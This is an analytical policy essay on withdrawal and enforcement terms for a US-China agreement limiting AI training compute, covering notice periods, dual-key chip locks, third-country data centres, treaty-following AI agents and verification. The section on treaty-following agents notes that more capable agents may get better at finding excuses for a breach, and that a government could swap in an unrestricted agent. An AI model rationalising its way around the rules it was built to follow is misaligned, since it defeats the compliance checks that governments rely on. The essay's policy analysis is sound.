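The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has no end date. A country could leave on 12 months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, the same test as in the ABM Treaty. During those months it would have to send its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment to places the governing council approved, or make them permanently inoperable. After leaving, it could still face sanctions, cyber sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes if there was credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence.

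Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these duties go beyond what they readily found in earlier withdrawal clauses. The duties cover any cluster larger than 16 H100 chips, so the United States would have to ship out or destroy most of its AI industry to leave. A president who had campaigned against the agreement would be very unlikely to do that, and a Chinese threat to bomb data centres in Texas would not be very credible. The clause might work against a small country, but probably not against the United States or China, the two countries that matter most.

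Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends only four months' notice of withdrawal. He imagines an agreement among China and the members of NATO that caps the computing power used in training. It would last five years while a new organisation worked out when the members could safely relax the cap. Finke worries that a country outside the agreement could buy enough chips to train at the cap and start building. Members would need to leave before it caught up, so the notice period is meant to benefit a member that leaves rather than those that stay. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a sample of 86 agreements.

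If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty that does not mention withdrawal does not generally permit it, unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Leaving would then be unlawful but no harder in practice.

### How far a state could get before notice ran out

A country could start building a data centre the day it gives notice. Finke cites a record build time of about four months for a large AI facility, and 12 months for the fastest planned site with a gigawatt of power, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reported build times from just over a year to about 3.6 years among the large sites that the research institute Epoch AI tracks.

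| Site begun on the day of notice | Building time | When 4 months' notice ends | When 12 months' notice ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Built at record speed | About 4 months | Just opening | Open for 8 months |
| Fastest planned gigawatt site | 12 months | A third of the time gone | Just opening |
| Slowest of the large sites | About 43 months | 9% of the time gone | 28% of the time gone |

With four months' notice, a leaving country could build a site at record speed and open it on the day its obligations ended. The other side would have the same four months to build, but if it took two months to decide, its site would open two months after the leaving country's. With 12 months' notice, the other side would have more time to respond, but the leaving country could finish a gigawatt site, or three record-speed sites one after another. An ordinary withdrawal clause would not prevent this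 construction, because a treaty that limits only training does not prohibit it.

A government planning to leave could also start preparing before it gives notice. When it has no better evidence, Epoch AI assumes that a data centre starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished. A country that already had empty buildings, power lines and a supply of chips might therefore have a new site running in about five months. Negotiators could reduce this advantage by banning the installation of new chips from the day any party gives notice.

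Existing chips are a bigger problem. The time needed to reach a training limit is

*t* = *C* / (*n* × *r*)

where *C* is the limit in arithmetic operations, *n* the number of chips and *r* the useful operations each performs per second. Scher and colleagues' limit is 10^24 operations. An H100 manages about 4 × 10^14 a second in a well-run training job, so 10,000 of them would pass the limit in about three days, and 100,000 in seven hours. Unless the leaving country had really given up its chips, the notice period would delay a forbidden run but not make it any slower once it began.

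Equal notice periods also protect China less than the United States. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, the Huawei site would need about 27 months to reach Colossus 2's present capacity. Twelve months' notice of an American exit would therefore not give China time to catch up, so Beijing has good reason to ask for something stronger than a notice clause.

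### Chips that need both governments' keys

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe chips whose rules no single government could change. Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof casing with a security processor, which would disable the chip if anyone tried to break in. Their basic version works like this:

1. Each participating government, or group of governments, holds a secret digital key. The manufacturer builds the matching public keys into every device, so the device can recognise their signatures.
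2. A new set of rules, such as a lower limit on training, takes effect only if all of them sign it.
3. Each set of rules expires after a fixed time, perhaps three months. Some fraction of the governments, such as a majority, can sign an extension if they cannot agree on new rules.
4. If nobody installs an extension or new rules in time, the chip locks.

Under this system, a president could announce a withdrawal but could not unlock the chips already in American data centres. The United States would have to make new ones without the lock, which would take time and give China some warning. Aarne and Petrie point out that no country currently contains the whole supply chain for the most advanced chips. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the signatures could reach the chips by any channel, so even a data centre with no internet connection could take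 part.

The extension rule is awkward with only two governments. If one signature is enough, either government can keep its chips running under the old rules indefinitely. If both must sign, either can shut down the other's AI by refusing, perhaps during a crisis over Taiwan. Scher and colleagues mention shared licences and mutual kill switches as options but leave them out of their draft.

AI chips already have security features that can protect data and confirm which software is running, but their makers designed them for commercial customers, not to resist a foreign intelligence service. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that engineers could probably design and test one version of a more secure device in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025)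 warns that early versions may have to compromise on security.

A determined government could attack the casing, make unlocked chips in secret or corrupt the production line. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing one finished device in a thousand. If someone slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, the tests would have a 63% chance of including at least one. The governments could also fit each device with two security processors, one from each side, and have the device lock if their outputs differed.

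The worst outcome would be for the locks to fail on only one side. If China found a way to unlock its own chips, it could refuse to sign any new rules and leave American chips restricted. The United States would then need time to break its own locks, whereas under an agreement based only on inspection it could respond the same day.

### Data centres in third countries

Scher and colleagues also mention putting important AI infrastructure in third countries, where the host could confiscate or destroy it if its owner left the agreement. Iran did something similar in December 2015, when it shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia under the nuclear deal. After the deal began to collapse, Iran had to enrich more uranium instead of taking the old stock back.

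Companies already rent computing power across borders, but no government appears to have placed its AI chips abroad as security for an agreement. The host would have to be a country that both governments trusted and neither could coerce, which rules out most places with enough electricity. Neither military would want its computing there. A government could also copy its AI models home before leaving the agreement, since the models fit on a few storage drives.

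The guarantee would weaken as chip production grew. Suppose a country kept half its chips abroad and lost them on the day it left, when its total stock was doubling every year. If it kept all its new chips at home, it could replace the lost ones in about seven months.

### Benefits released in stages

Governments could instead reward compliance as it happens, just as Russia was paid on delivery under the uranium deal. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which only countries that an international agency had found compliant could buy the best AI chips in large quantities. The United States already licenses chip exports and can refuse the next shipment, so the new part of the proposal is the link to international inspection.

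Chips are less suitable for this than reactor fuel because a chip works for years, while a power station uses up its fuel and needs more. China could accept several shipments, stop admitting inspectors and keep using the chips it had. Chips with expiring licences would solve that problem, but they would bring back the dispute over who holds the keys.

China would also have reason to doubt the seller. The proposal's main aim is to limit adversaries' access to advanced chips, particularly China's, so Beijing would probably see it as an export control with inspections. Washington could withhold a shipment over an unrelated dispute, as it did with nuclear plant parts in 2025. The reward will lose value as China's own chips improve.

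### AI agents that follow a treaty

Governments increasingly use AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. *Treaty-Following AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that states build their agents to refuse any action that would breach a named treaty. Before acting, an agent would check for a possible conflict with the treaty, find the relevant provision, consider plausible interpretations and estimate the risk of a breach. If the risk was too high, it would refuse and might suggest a lawful alternative.

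This device could work without a binding treaty or a vote in Congress, because two governments could sign a political commitment and have their agents treat its text as strict law. The paper leaves open how such a text should handle withdrawal. If it included a notice period, agents would presumably keep refusing forbidden work until the period ended, even if a president ordered them to start sooner.

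AI systems can already do some of the legal reasoning. Researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the 2025 Jessup competition, a mock trial contest in international law, and the arguments received average to superior scores. Judges praised their organisation but found the legal analysis weaker. In other tests, models correctly described how lawyers identify customary international law but used a different method to reach their own answers.

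The paper judged the agents of its time too brittle for this use. Agents have since become much more capable, but that does not necessarily make them more obedient, and it may make them better at finding excuses for a breach. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that a few years of engineering work could probably make the AI systems of the time refuse to violate international agreements, but that this might be extremely difficult with more advanced systems.

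A government could defeat the arrangement by switching to an agent without the restriction. The other side would need a way to check which model was running on which chips, so treaty-following AI depends on the verification it is supposed to make easier.

### A statute against leaving and a permanent commission

Congress could ban a president from leaving or suspending a compute agreement without its approval, as it has done for NATO. The ban would need to cover the small decisions that keep inspections going, for example by setting a deadline for inspectors' visas. It could also deny money for sending a withdrawal notice and authorise either house to sue. A judge might order officials to process a visa or maintain a chip registry, even if that judge would never order a president to defend an ally.

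No court has ruled on such a law, and a president could delay inspections for months while a lawsuit went on. China's legislature could pass a matching law, but nobody in China could use it against the Party leadership, so some senators would reasonably ask why only the American president should be bound.

A permanent joint commission would be much less controversial. Scher and colleagues propose a council, initially just the United States and China, with a technical body under it. A government accused of a violation would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. Inspectors could demand access to a suspicious site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. But the council would have to approve each of these inspections by consensus, so either country could veto inspections of its own sites.

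Joint commissions have worked under several arms treaties, but a government can disable one by refusing to attend, as Russia did under New START. Negotiators could limit the damage from such a break by having the commission store sealed copies of the chip registry and camera recordings in a third country, so that inspectors would at least know where the chips were when the break began.

### Why a harder exit can encourage cheating

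A government's view of AI could change within a year or two of signing. Finke argues that countries will therefore prefer agreements with a plausible way out, and that they are more likely to violate an agreement that preserves too little of their sovereignty. Very strict exit terms could also keep countries from joining, since few American senators, for example, would vote to give China a key to American chips.

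Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a country that left openly would lose its large clusters and could face attack if it rebuilt them. A country caught cheating while still a member could also lose hardware and face sanctions or force. If the two penalties are about equal, a government that wants to leave and thinks it might escape detection will prefer to cheat.

Aarne and Petrie offer a simple model of that temptation. Two rivals can keep an agreement or race for dominance, and a race carries some risk *c* of a catastrophe that ruins both. In a simplified version, give the existing balance of power a value of 1, victory 1.5, and defeat or catastrophe 0. If the first to break the agreement has a 75% chance of winning a race that avoids catastrophe, the value of breaking it is

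(1 − *c*) × 0.75 × 1.5

This is less than 1 when *c* is above about 11%, so a government that believed the risk was higher than that would keep the agreement. If a secret head start raised the chance of winning to 90%, the government would keep the agreement only if it believed the risk exceeded 26%. Aarne and Petrie therefore think inspection would usually be more stable than locked chips, because inspection lets the victim of a breach respond sooner and leaves the cheat with a smaller lead. The result depends heavily on what leaders believe, and a leader who dismissed the risk of catastrophe would break the agreement in every version.

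A milder exit clause would probably work better than the draft's, because a country would lose less by leaving openly than by getting caught breaking the agreement. It might require 12 months' notice, keep inspectors in place until the last day and ban the installation of new chips in the meantime, but let the country keep the data centres it already had.

### The case against signing

Some analysts think no exit clause could make such an agreement worthwhile. R Street warns that limits hurt whoever keeps them, drawing partly on the Washington Naval Treaty. By the time Japan gave notice in 1934, the other navies had spent years planning around the treaty's limits. R Street expects a similar result with AI, because an observer could not tell a research programme that complied with a treaty from one that broke it.

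Dodge and Hochberg (2026) expect China to sign an agreement with the intention of cheating. Their paper, *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, was written for the National Institute for Public Policy, a defence think tank in Virginia. It argues that American courts would make American companies comply, while the Communist Party could ensure that Chinese companies did not. It also argues that anything that slowed both countries would help China, because China is behind. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to develop AI as fast as it can and deny China chips, chipmaking tools and skilled people.

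Distrust of China extends beyond think tanks and across party lines. Semafor quoted Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator, as "not sure that China is a trustworthy partner", while the Republican James Lankford favoured talks leading to "some kind of international agreement". In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire takes a middle position: he expects Beijing to negotiate in bad faith, but would still hold narrow talks while tightening export controls.

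The naval treaty is weaker evidence than R Street suggests. Japan had to give two years' notice, so the limits lasted until the end of 1936. Britain began building two new battleships on 1 January 1937, ten months before Japan started the *Yamato*. The notice period worked, although Britain's fleet was still too small for the war that followed. Finke counts the same treaty as a relative success.

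Dodge and Hochberg's claim about American compliance is half right, because the law restrains American companies but has not kept presidents from leaving agreements. Their point about slowing both countries is stronger, at least against a cap on training, which would restrict the leader more, but it has little force against a registry with inspections, which would not slow anyone much.

Dodge and Hochberg say that computing power does not lend itself to inspection, yet their alternative, export controls, works only if officials can find out where chips go. They concede that enforcement is poor, citing a Reuters review that found at least 11 Chinese organisations seeking restricted American chips through cloud services. Better tracking would help both policies, but export controls can tolerate more mistakes because the United States does not limit itself in return. Dodge and Hochberg also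 cite estimates that the American advantage in these supplies has a half-life of five to ten years. If so, Washington would have more to bargain with now than in the 2030s.

### What legal form can do about secret breach

Scher and Thiergart argue that AI verification is possible because physical access can often replace technology that is not ready. Inspectors could, for example, divide a data centre into groups of 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The chips could still answer users' questions, but they could not efficiently take part in a large training run. This division would probably require only minor changes to existing equipment, while most of the other methods they studied need years of research.

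That answer works only for sites that inspectors know about. If a government hid 1,000 H100s in an ordinary industrial building, they would use less than two megawatts with cooling, no more than many factories. Scher and colleagues expect satellites to spot sites with more than 10,000 such chips, ten times as many. The hidden site could still pass their limit of 10^24 operations in about 29 days.

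The chance of finding that building would be almost the same under a treaty the Senate approved unanimously as under an informal agreement. Detection would depend on chip sales records, intelligence and people willing to talk. A notice period or a ban on withdrawal would make no difference, because the government would not be trying to leave. A binding agreement would help a little after discovery, since the other side could claim a material breach and lawfully suspend its own obligations.

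Domestic law can help somewhat more by protecting informants. Scher and colleagues' draft would void any contract term, such as a non-disclosure clause, that stopped workers from reporting violations, and would offer informants and their families asylum abroad. In the United States, Congress could make that protection enforceable in court. A Chinese engineer would probably need to leave the country before reporting a hidden data centre.
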